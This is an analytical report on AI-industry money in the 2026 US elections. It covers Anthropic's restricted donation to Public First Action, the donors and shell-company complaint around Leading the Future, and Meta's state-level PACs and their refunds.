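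Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million that it can spend as it likes, and it plans to put $20 million into public education and $10 million into elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can run its whole education program on the company's gift, which frees the $20 million it had set aside.

It can't put all of that into elections, because on the usual reading of the tax rule, election work must stay under half of its spending. But its total budget has risen from $30 million to $50 million, so its limit on election spending has risen from just under $15 million to just under $25 million. It could raise its election budget from $10 million to nearly $25 million and put the remaining $5 million of its own money into education. None of the company's gift would have gone to elections, and the nonprofit's accounts would show that it had kept its promise.

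The same gift could also pay for education in practice, as labeled. That would happen if the nonprofit kept its election budget at $10 million and doubled its education program to $40 million. A restriction like this one matters most to a group with little other money. If the nonprofit had no other donors, the restriction would keep it out of elections altogether.

Public First Action says it had about $60 million from other donors, more than twice the $24.3 million it sent to the super PACs. To keep election work under half of its spending, it had to spend slightly more than $24.3 million on other things. Anthropic's $40 million, if spent as agreed, could cover all of that.

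If the fundraising claim is accurate, the other donors' money could have paid for both the super PACs and enough education work to satisfy the tax rule, so the election spending may not have depended on Anthropic. But nobody outside the group knows how its leaders would have divided a smaller budget.

Citation Needed lists only one payment from the nonprofit to the super PACs before Anthropic's February announcement, for $50,000 on December 24. Between February 17 and February 24, the nonprofit sent them $5.5 million. The timing is some evidence that the nonprofit spent more freely because of Anthropic's gift. But the network was also active in Texas and North Carolina, which held their primaries on March 3, so it had good reason to move money in late February anyway.

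Anthropic's second gift has a weaker connection to the network's largest campaign. Jobs and Democracy spent about $15 million on Bores before the June 23 primary, and only about $5 million of its money came from sources other than the nonprofit. Unless it ran up large debts, it must have received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit by then, a month before Anthropic announced its second $20 million. That gift could have freed money for the Bores campaign only if the nonprofit's leaders already expected it. They may have had more use for it elsewhere. A filing by Defending Our Values PAC (2026) lists $5.3 million in receipts for the year through June 3, and the committee took in about $3 million more by the end of September.

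Anthropic's gift may also have helped indirectly. Transformer argued that the mistaken belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns made Public First look like a credible match for Leading the Future. That could draw in other donors and reassure politicians that someone would defend them if they supported regulation. Neither Anthropic nor the group corrected the belief for two months. Transformer concluded in April that without Anthropic's money the network might be a "paper tiger." That now looks wrong, because the super PACs had spent $3.48 million at that point and went on to spend more than seven times as much.

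FEC filings record the date and amount of each payment from the nonprofit to a super PAC, but not whose money it was or what the nonprofit spent on public education. Its tax return for 2026, due next year, should separate political spending from the rest. The nonprofit's internal accounts could confirm that it kept Anthropic's money separate, but they could not show what it would have done without the gift.

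### Were these "Anthropic-backed" super PACs?

Many news outlets kept linking the super PACs to Anthropic after the condition became public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) had made the same link in February, before outsiders knew of the condition. In June, Fortune (2026) wrote that two AI companies had just spent $27 million on the Manhattan race, although the money came from the two networks, not from Anthropic or OpenAI themselves. In September, Houghtaling (2026), in *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really About*, described "super PACs backed by AI giant Anthropic". Citation Needed calls the network "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, was more careful and reported that Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections.

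"Backed by Anthropic" is easier to defend as a description of the three super PACs than "funded chiefly by Anthropic," which goes beyond the evidence. Anthropic was the largest known donor to their parent organization, Public First Action, whose founders also ran two of the super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its employees also gave to the super PACs directly, without any restriction. But no filing lists the company as a donor to any of the three, and Public First Action's own fundraising claim implies that most of its money came from others, at least until July.

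Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers April through June, lists those personal gifts. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, gave $999,900. Shauna Kravec gave $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. Together they gave $3.15 million, more than 90% of what the super PAC raised in those three months. Leike, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, also gave $100,000 to each of the other two super PACs, and Lofgren gave $5,000 to the Republican one.

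That comes to about $3.36 million from Anthropic's people, which is more than eight times what AnthroPAC raised but only about 11 percent of the money the three super PACs received.

The filings show much more about where these gifts went than about where the company's $40 million went. The Public First super PAC began April with about $446,000. By June 3, it had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, and the only other large sum it had received was Amodei's gift, dated May 4. So at least $850,000 of Amodei's money must have gone to Jobs and Democracy. Between June 8 and June 11, Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave the super PAC $2.15 million. On June 12, eleven days before the Manhattan primary, it sent Jobs and Democracy another $2 million. The records don't show which advertisements this money paid for, but Jobs and Democracy was spending most of its money on Bores.

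Amodei could spend his own money in ways that Anthropic had ruled out for company funds. Politicians affected by the spending may not care much whether the money was his or the company's. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, told "the two big AI companies" in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of them.

### Is Anthropic paying for rules that suit its business?

Citation Needed notes that critics have suggested Anthropic promotes policies that would help it commercially. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that Anthropic had an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states like California, according to 404 Media. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation and supported SB 53, a California law that makes large AI companies publish their safety protocols.

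The accusation of commercial self-interest combines four claims: that Anthropic pays to promote certain rules, that the rules would help its business, that it promotes them for that reason, and that they are therefore bad for the public. Nobody disputes the first, but the others each need separate evidence.

**Would the rules help Anthropic?** The usual argument is that regulation has fixed costs, such as lawyers, testing and paperwork, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. Anthropic's answer in February was that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. SB 53 takes a similar approach, covering companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer for small developers, but it doesn't address competition among large ones. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has less to change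 than a rival that doesn't, so a rule requiring both would cost the rival more.

Some of the policies would clearly burden Anthropic. A government with the power to block dangerous models would use it on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The company's opposition to preemption is also hard to explain by cost alone, because if following 50 sets of state rules is as expensive as the rest of the industry says, Anthropic will have to pay for it too.

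The charge of self-interest is strongest for export controls and limits on distillation. Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips or train on Claude's answers are weaker competitors. Anthropic defends these policies on national security grounds and may be right, but it would have a business reason to support them even if it were wrong. However, they wouldn't give it much advantage over OpenAI or Google, which would benefit in the same way.

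**Is that why Anthropic supports them?** Anthropic denies it, but it would probably do so even if it were true. Employees who own shares in the company gain when it does well, so their large gifts, though made with their own money, don't show whether they acted from belief or financial interest. Gifts from people elsewhere are more useful evidence. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000 to the Public First super PAC, Todor Markov of Meta's AI lab gave $100,000 to the other two, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000. Cohen, who gave $500,000, works at a university. None of them has an obvious reason to want Anthropic to beat its rivals. Their gifts make it harder to dismiss the cause as a front for one company, although they don't show what Anthropic's own executives were thinking.

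A better test would be a safety rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. If the company spent significant money supporting such a rule, the self-interest explanation would look weak. The critics would have a much stronger case if it kept finding reasons to oppose such rules.

The rules would not be bad just because Anthropic profited from them. Drug-testing requirements protect large pharmaceutical companies from cheaper competitors, but they also protect patients. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason to examine the company's evidence closely and to look for exemptions written in its favor. Whether the government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model depends on how likely such models are and how well officials could identify them, not on Anthropic's profits.

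## Who funded Leading the Future, and what did it want?

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, and launched publicly later that month, promising to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI. The name refers to both the main super PAC and the network around it. Public First's founders later set up their own network to counter Leading the Future.

The two people who run Leading the Future come from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto worked for Chuck Schumer and for Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor of New York. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake,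 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose method Leading the Future adopted.

### A method borrowed from crypto

Fairshake, which counted Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors, became well known in the 2024 elections. It built a very large fund and publicized it. It supported friendly candidates in both parties so that it would have allies whoever won, and attacked a few opponents hard enough for the others to notice. It spent $10 million opposing Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

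Leading the Future had a good reason to advertise the size of its fund, because a large fund could influence legislators before any of it was spent on their races. For example, a member of Congress considering a strict AI bill might drop the idea if she knows that a group with $50 million in the bank spent heavily against the last person who sponsored one. The group would then get what it wants without spending anything on her race. Its spending could therefore understate its influence, though this is hard to check because there is no record of bills that nobody introduces.

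The threat works only if politicians fear the group's advertisements more than they fear being associated with its support. Brad Carson of Public First told the news site NOTUS that AI would be harder to win on because it is a technology "that everyone has a view on." Carson runs the rival network and had an interest in saying this, but others soon began treating the group's support as a liability. In April 2026, advocacy organizations asked a group of Democrats to refuse it. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers asked party leaders to do the same, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

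### What the group said it wanted

At its launch, Leading the Future said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or make AI's benefits harder to spread. It would also oppose the people who support such policies. Vlasto and Moffatt complained that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules. By 2026 their language was softer. When the group endorsed three House Democrats, Vlasto said its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that creates jobs, beats China and protects children, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems*.

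Critics think the softer language hides the same aim. NOTUS called "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, says the donors want to keep AI "largely unregulated." The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accuses the network of trying to block the strongest safety measures and keep supporters of those measures out of Congress.

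The donors' record gives the critics a good argument. In 2025, both Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which included no federal safety rules to replace the states' laws. Leading the Future and its nonprofit then ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

In 2026, though, the group also supported some state laws. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the nonprofit endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, and that Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act. Neither endorsement was much of a concession. The Illinois bill had already passed, and the group had spent millions against Alex Bores, who wrote the New York law. All three House Democrats the group endorsed had also called for AI regulation.

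"Largely unregulated" therefore slightly overstates the group's stated position in 2026, but it fits the group's original position. Transformer suggests that the donors had begun to disagree. OpenAI was becoming more open to state laws that could serve as a model for Congress, while another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the Illinois bill and the RAISE Act. A phrase like "national framework" suits a divided coalition because it could describe a strict federal law or one that required very little.

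### The donors

Four people gave almost all of the money that the network's super PACs reported receiving. The table combines Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's filings, with NOTUS's report on the network's 2025 donors and a 2026 legal complaint.

| Donor | Amount | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Half on August 22, 2025, half on February 11, 2026 | Leading the Future |
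| Ben Horowitz, Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Same two dates | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | $12.5 million | September 12, 2025 | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, technology investor | $500,000 | October 21, 2025 | Think Big |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | $250,000 | Late 2025 | American Mission |
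| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | 2025 | Leading the Future |

These gifts add up to $75.85 million. Some accounts count the $25 million from each founder of Andreessen Horowitz twice by also listing it as $50 million from the firm. The main super PAC raised only about $75 million in all, too little to include another $50 million.

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and in February it told the New York Times to expect the second half by the end of March. The second half never came, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time." The public learned of this only on September 30. The Brockmans gave another $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump.

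### Was this OpenAI's money?

OpenAI itself has not given money to Leading the Future and is not among the network's reported donors. In February 2026 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, told staff that the company would not follow Anthropic in funding political groups. He said OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending, according to Gold in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. On June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company said that it had made no gifts to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity," and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations.

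Lehane was among the people who advised on setting up the Leading the Future network. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Vlasto to help lead it, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane "was consulted" at the start and has no current role.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." Asked later how the leaders divided the work, he said "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Moffatt and Vlasto. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions.

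Leamer may have been using the company's name to refer to its president's money, as many reporters did. Outsiders can't confirm that because the nonprofit's donors are secret. But Leamer's remark shows that, regardless of what is in the filings, someone senior in the network thought of OpenAI as a funder with influence.

OpenAI's employees weren't satisfied with the distinction either. They pressed Lehane about it at a tense meeting in May. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed the company's statement for staff on June 1. In his message ten days later, Brockman said he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. In July, some employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that opposes Leading the Future. The Alliance says pressure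 from inside and outside OpenAI changed Brockman's mind. It has an interest in claiming credit, but Brockman gave much the same reason in his message.

OpenAI thus ended up in nearly the opposite position from Anthropic: the company gave nothing, while its president's money went straight into elections.

### How the parts fit together

The main super PAC mostly collects large donations and passes them on. By the end of June 2026, it had sent $20 million to each of two other super PACs, one for each party, and $3 million to a state committee in Florida. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed.

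| Part | Started | What it does | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | August 2025 | Raises money and funds the others | None listed |
| American Mission | August 2025 | Supports Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Think Big | October 2025 | Supports Democrats and opposes one | $18.7 million |
| Build American AI | October 2025 | Nonprofit; runs issue campaigns | Not an election committee |
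| Building the Future | Announced August 2026; first ads in October | Supports candidates who favor data centers | $2.5 million |

Think Big and American Mission have almost identical mission statements, with only the party changed. Having two committees lets the network appeal to each party's voters in their own terms. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA." Another advertisement called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom the network supported, a "MAGA warrior." A single committee running both advertisements would have had trouble justifying them to either candidate's supporters.

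Build American AI handles work that isn't formally about elections. Its director, Leamer, previously led the Digital First Project, which Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* ties to Moffatt's firm. At its launch, the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It has also paid for social media influencers to promote American AI. In June, it admitted that one of its vendors had run anonymous X accounts that posed as ordinary users. OpenAI had condemned this kind of fake grassroots campaigning days earlier.

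In August 2026 the nonprofit turned to data centers, the buildings of computers that AI companies need and many communities were trying to keep out. It began a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and said it would start a super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates in state and federal races, according to Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). All of the super PAC's federal spending went to one person, Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican.

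Building the Future had reported no income by September 30, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and didn't start advertising until mid-October. Its September figures therefore didn't show who was paying for the $2.5 million of advertising that voters in South Carolina saw. If the nonprofit paid, the original donors may never become public.

### Did the network really raise $140 million?

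In April 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Citation Needed lists $80.8 million for the federal committees, but that total counts a transfer of about $5 million from Leading the Future to Think Big as new money. Outside donors had given the committees about $76 million, all of it before April, which is roughly $64 million less than the announced total.

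Part of it must be Build American AI's money, which doesn't appear in FEC filings. The nonprofit had about $50 million in the bank at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Little of that can have come from the main super PAC, which raised $50.3 million in 2025 and had $39.3 million left. Of the $11 million it paid out, $10 million went to Think Big and American Mission, which leaves too little for the $5 million that NOTUS reported it gave the nonprofit that year.

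The rest of the gap is probably money that donors had promised but not yet given. In January the group announced that it had raised $125 million and had $70 million in cash. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that filings at that point showed $50.8 million raised and $49.6 million in cash. If the nonprofit had received the missing $74 million, it would have had only about $20 million left, so it would have spent about $54 million within months of its launch, far more than the $10 million campaign it is known for.

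The numbers fit much better if the $125 million included the second $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and the second $25 million from the Brockmans, neither of which had arrived yet. Adding those gifts to the $50.8 million gives about $101 million. The remaining $24 million would be the nonprofit's, which is close to the $20 million in cash missing from the filings.

The April announcement supports this reading. The group's stated total had risen by about $15 million since January, although the main super PAC alone had taken in $25 million from Andreessen and Horowitz. The total could have risen by less than $25 million only if the group had already counted some of that money. The announced figures are rounded, so this isn't conclusive. But if the reading is right, the $140 million included $25 million that the Brockmans never paid, and the network had raised about $115 million by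 April.

Candidates deciding in early 2026 whether to take on the AI industry heard the figure of $125 million, but the super PACs that could openly campaign against them had less than half of that. Leading the Future relies on deterrence, so an inflated figure could be nearly as useful to it as a real one until someone checked.

### What the money bought

The network's super PACs made 243 independent expenditures worth $37.6 million across 50 races, by Citation Needed's count. They spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, $8.2 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans.

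The network spent all of its opposition money against one candidate, Bores in New York, and this was its largest single expense. The next largest was $5.2 million for Graham, about half of it through Building the Future. The third largest was $1.4 million for Jesse L. Jackson, a House candidate in Illinois. The network also spent $1.2 million supporting Julia Letlow, who ran for the Senate in Louisiana. It spent $1.1 million each supporting McAdams in Utah, Ritchie Torres in New York and Melissa Bean in Illinois, and just under $1 million supporting Joseph Morelle in New York.

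Republicans got nearly two-thirds of the network's supportive spending, but much of that imbalance comes from Graham's race. Excluding that race, the network spent $13.6 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. All of its attack spending targeted candidates from one party.

Leading the Future took Fairshake's pattern of supporting many candidates and opposing few to an extreme. Apart from the Bores and Graham races, it spent an average of about $500,000 a race. That amount can matter in a House primary, where candidates are often little known, and it can earn some gratitude from an incumbent who would have won anyway. The campaign against Bores was also aimed at legislators considering a similar law, who could see the consequences he had faced for writing his.

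### The complaint about the Delaware companies

The public can see who funded Think Big and American Mission, but not whom they hired. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint accusing both super PACs of using two shell companies to hide who really received their money.

Think Big reported paying about $6.5 million, or 97 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission reported paying more than $4.1 million, or 94 percent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Lantern and Summit Ridge were both formed in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both used Nevada mail centers as their addresses, and neither had a website. The center found no clients for them outside the network. Yet they had supposedly supplied polling, research, television and digital advertising, text messages and several kinds of consulting. American Mission also reported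 paying Summit Ridge for banking fees.

The rule at issue, 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year and give the date, amount and purpose of each payment. A committee doesn't normally have to list its contractor's subcontractors. In a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC said the campaign didn't have to list a media firm's subcontractors because the firm was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions and that the super PACs must therefore name the firms that did the work.

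The FEC has enforced the rule before. Woody Jenkins, a Louisiana Senate candidate in 1996, routed payments through a media firm to hide that he had hired a phone company connected to the white supremacist David Duke, and his campaign settled with the FEC. Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign also settled, after using a contractor to conceal payments to an Iowa state senator.

But those cases had better evidence than this one. Jenkins admitted the purpose of the payments, while the center infers a purpose from dates, addresses and the range of services. It concedes that public records don't show whether the two companies have employees. Three FEC commissioners also took a narrower view of the rule in 2022, when they voted to dismiss a similar complaint against another committee. They thought a campaign must name a subcontractor only if the first company is "merely a conduit." Under that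 test, Lantern and Summit Ridge might not be in violation if they did some real work of their own.

The likely motive is less sinister than in the Jenkins case. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that consultants may not want the public to know they work for an unpopular industry. They may also fear losing business, because politicians expect consultants to work for only one party. Disclosure still matters because it can reveal when a super PAC and a candidate share a consultant, through whom they could coordinate illegally.

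The payments grew much larger after the complaint. By late October, Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Sledge's analysis of FEC records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal. The FEC still lacked the members it needed to act on the complaint, so the election ended without a ruling.

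## Why did Meta fund separate PACs for each party, and what did AI money do in state races?

Leading the Future and the Public First network spent most of their money on races for Congress, while Meta concentrated on the states. Meta put $65 million into committees that support candidates for state office, its biggest investment in an election so far. By the end of August 2026, those committees had returned $25 million of it.

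Meta also has an ordinary corporate PAC, formed in 2011, that works the way AnthroPAC does. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc* lists $663,200 in gifts from that PAC to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, 52 percent to Republicans and 46 percent to Democrats. Meta's $65 million for state races was almost 100 times as much.

### Meta's four committees

Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project in September 2025 and gave it $45 million. PYMNTS (2025) described it as a "non-federal super PAC" that would help elect state lawmakers friendly to AI and oppose those it considered unsupportive. Republican strategist Brian Baker leads it, and Axios reports that the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions is also involved. A second committee, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, received $20 million for races in that state.

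Of the other two committees, Forge the Future Project supports Republicans and started in Texas, while Making Our Tomorrow supports Democrats and started in Illinois. Their known spending went to state races, although Common Dreams reported that they would work on congressional races.

| Committee | Known money | Whom it supports | Where it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million from Meta; returned $22 million | State candidates of both parties | Outside the FEC, as a Section 527 group |
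| Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California | $20 million from Meta; returned $3 million | State candidates in California | Outside the FEC, as a Section 527 group |
| Forge the Future Project | Received $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | Republicans, starting in Texas | IRS and Texas |
| Making Our Tomorrow | Spent about $750,000 on the March 2026 primaries | Democrats, starting in Illinois | Illinois |

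The two large budgets already add up to $65 million, so the party committees' money must have come out of those budgets or been too small to change the rounded total. Axios' guide assigned the full $65 million to the two party committees, which doesn't fit the small sums those committees reported.

### Who can see the spending?

Meta describes its two large committees as Section 527 organizations, which are tax-exempt groups whose main purpose is to influence who wins public office. According to ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, 527 groups that don't report to the FEC generally report their donors and spending to the IRS. A group that works only on state and local races can skip the IRS reports if it regularly files public reports with a state.

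These committees disclose more than a 501(c)(4) nonprofit does, because a 527 group has to name its donors. But their records are scattered across the IRS database and each state's system. Someone who looked up Meta only on the FEC's website would find its corporate PAC and miss these committees, whose budget is 100 times larger.

Even specialists have trouble tracking AI money in state races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, put Meta's spending at $1.9 million through June 22 and called the two large committees "dormant." But it drew on filings from the FEC, Texas and Illinois, so it would have missed anything they spent in California. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) gave a spending total of $55.5 million, which covered only federal races.

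### Why have a PAC for each party?

Meta publicly explained the PACs in terms of state regulation rather than party. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, complained of a patchwork of state rules that "threaten homegrown innovation and investments in AI," according to Quartz. Supporters of preemption make the same complaint and want Congress to fix the problem. Meta's plan could work without action by Congress because it aimed to change who writes the state rules.

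Funding a separate PAC for each party makes sense because Republicans control some state legislatures, such as the one in Texas, and Democrats control others, such as the one in Illinois. A friendly Republican in Illinois can do little to help Meta stop a bill there, because Democrats can pass it without her vote. Many districts are also so safe for one party that its primary decides who will hold the seat. To influence a Democratic primary in Chicago, Meta needs a group that Democrats might listen to, and they would be less likely to listen to one that also promotes Texas Republicans.

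Leading the Future split its super PACs by party for a similar reason, but both were seeking allies in the same Congress, which either party might soon control. Meta's party committees started in states where only one party had power, and each supported that party, so Meta gave to both parties nationally but only one in each of those states.

State races are also cheap. Bloomberg Government's *DraftKings, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz Flood Cash to State Races* (2026) reports that a group funded by two sports betting companies spent more than $2.2 million on advertisements against Rusty Glover, a Republican who opposes gambling and ran for the Alabama senate. His district has fewer than 150,000 residents, so the group spent more than $14 per resident. Spending at that rate in a congressional district, which has about 760,000 people, would cost about $11 million.

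Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a super PAC's money can determine who can run a viable campaign. This is more plausible in state legislative races, where candidates are used to small budgets, than in congressional races.

Meta's critics saw the plan as a way to buy protection from regulation. One Democratic candidate for the US House told Common Dreams, "We can't afford more corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech." Meta states in its published policy that it does not make campaign contributions in the expectation of getting something in return. It also says it supports candidates who agree with its policy views and business interests.

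Both statements from Meta could be true. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI groups try to elect "kindred spirits" rather than change anyone's mind. A company that does this doesn't need to bargain with the candidate. But Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told the same paper that the spending also affects other lawmakers, who may fear angering such a rich industry. Both were talking about Congress, but Vandewalker's point should apply at least as well to state legislators, who have less money to defend themselves.

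Meta also wants state laws that have little to do with AI. It complains of a patchwork of state laws on teenagers' use of social media, and wants app stores, rather than its own apps such as Instagram, to check ages and get parents' approval. State legislators vote on those bills too, so a legislator whom Meta helped because of her views on AI could be just as useful to it on child safety.

### Texas and Illinois

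Forge the Future spent $1.36 million in the first three months of 2026, according to its IRS filing. The Texas Tribune reported that more than $1.2 million went into the March primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, where officials disagree about whether to regulate them during a water crisis. The leaders of both chambers have made data centers a priority for the legislative session that begins in January 2027, so Meta had a direct business interest in who would serve in it.

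In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow supported four candidates in the Democratic legislative primaries on March 17, and three of them lost. IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* names all four. Paul Kendrick won the nomination for a Chicago seat, while Aja Kearney, Adam Braun and Jamie Andrade, a sitting member of the Illinois House, lost. The committee spent about $750,000, an average of nearly $190,000 per candidate. It reported at least $286,000 of that in the last two weeks of the campaign, much of it for digital advertisements, mailers and contacting voters.

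American Future PAC, which DraftKings and FanDuel fund, also supported the three losing candidates. It spent more than $2.5 million on ten legislative races, and its candidates won seven. The three who lost were the only ones Meta also supported. If both groups spread their money evenly, each of the three had about $440,000 in outside support.

Four races are too few to tell whether Meta's support hurt the candidates. Even if each had a 50 percent chance of winning, one or none of the four would win about 31 percent of the time. Meta may also have chosen difficult races, since there is little reason to spend on a candidate who is sure to win. But the result is evidence against the idea that a few hundred thousand dollars is enough to win a seat in a state legislature.

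Andrade's defeat is the most striking, because incumbents rarely lose primaries. Miguel Alvelo Rivera, who won the nomination, was backed by United Working Families, a left-wing political group. The group's *Statement on the 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026) condemned the "dark money" in the Illinois primaries. It also congratulated Shantel Franklin, whom the sports betting companies had supported, so the candidates didn't split neatly into those backed by corporate money and those favored by its opponents.

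### Why did Meta get $25 million back?

The American Technology Excellence Project refunded $22 million in two payments in July and August, and the California committee refunded $3 million in August. The New York Times revealed the refunds on October 16, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). A Meta spokesperson told the Times that the refunds were part of "adjustments" and declined to explain further.

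Public anger at AI is one possible reason. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that AI companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." He was explaining why the AI super PACs had pulled back from congressional races, but Meta, which builds data centers, had at least as much reason to worry. Its support would do little for a candidate if its name lost them votes, and the Illinois results may have reinforced that lesson.

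The election calendar may also help explain why Meta took back unused money in the summer. If Meta planned to choose among candidates of the ruling party, it had little left to do after the primaries, which usually decide who wins in safe districts. Many states had held theirs by August. But Meta knew the calendar when it set the budget, so the calendar doesn't explain why so much money was unused.

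Meta's national committee returned nearly half of its $45 million, while its California committee returned only 15 percent of its $20 million. California is Meta's home state and one of the most active in writing AI law. The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Employees of Anthropic, which often disagrees with Meta about regulation, had given Becerra about $470,000 before the primary.

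Meta and Google also supported another super PAC in California, which focused on the state legislature, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supported Alex Bores in New York, spent millions of his own money on state and local races in California.

After the refunds, Meta's committees had at most $40 million of the original $65 million to spend. Their known spending totals about $3.3 million, or about 8 percent of the $40 million: $1.36 million by Forge the Future through March, about $750,000 in Illinois and $1.2 million for Becerra. The true figure is probably higher, because Anastasakos reports that the committees were active in states considering AI laws or a halt to data center construction. Some of the money may also be unspent. The committees' reports for the end of 2026 should give a more precise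 figure.

### Florida: both sides support the same man

The other two networks did their largest known spending on a single state race in Florida, where both supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom President Trump had endorsed for governor. By August 17, the day before the primary, each had spent more than $2 million on ads for him, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026). That was about four times what Leading the Future typically spent on a congressional race.

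Florida's next governor would have a lot of influence over the state's AI law. Departing governor Ron DeSantis pushed for an "AI Bill of Rights," which failed in the legislature in 2026. His successor could revive it or drop it in favor of the light national standard that Trump wants. State officials can also act against AI companies without a new law. On June 1, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026).

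Leading the Future announced in February that it would spend $5 million on Donalds. WYSU (2026) reported in June that the group had funded a PAC supporting him, probably the Florida committee that received $3 million from the network. Its advertisements promoted Trump's endorsement and didn't mention AI. Public First Action started in mid-July with an advertisement praising Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI.

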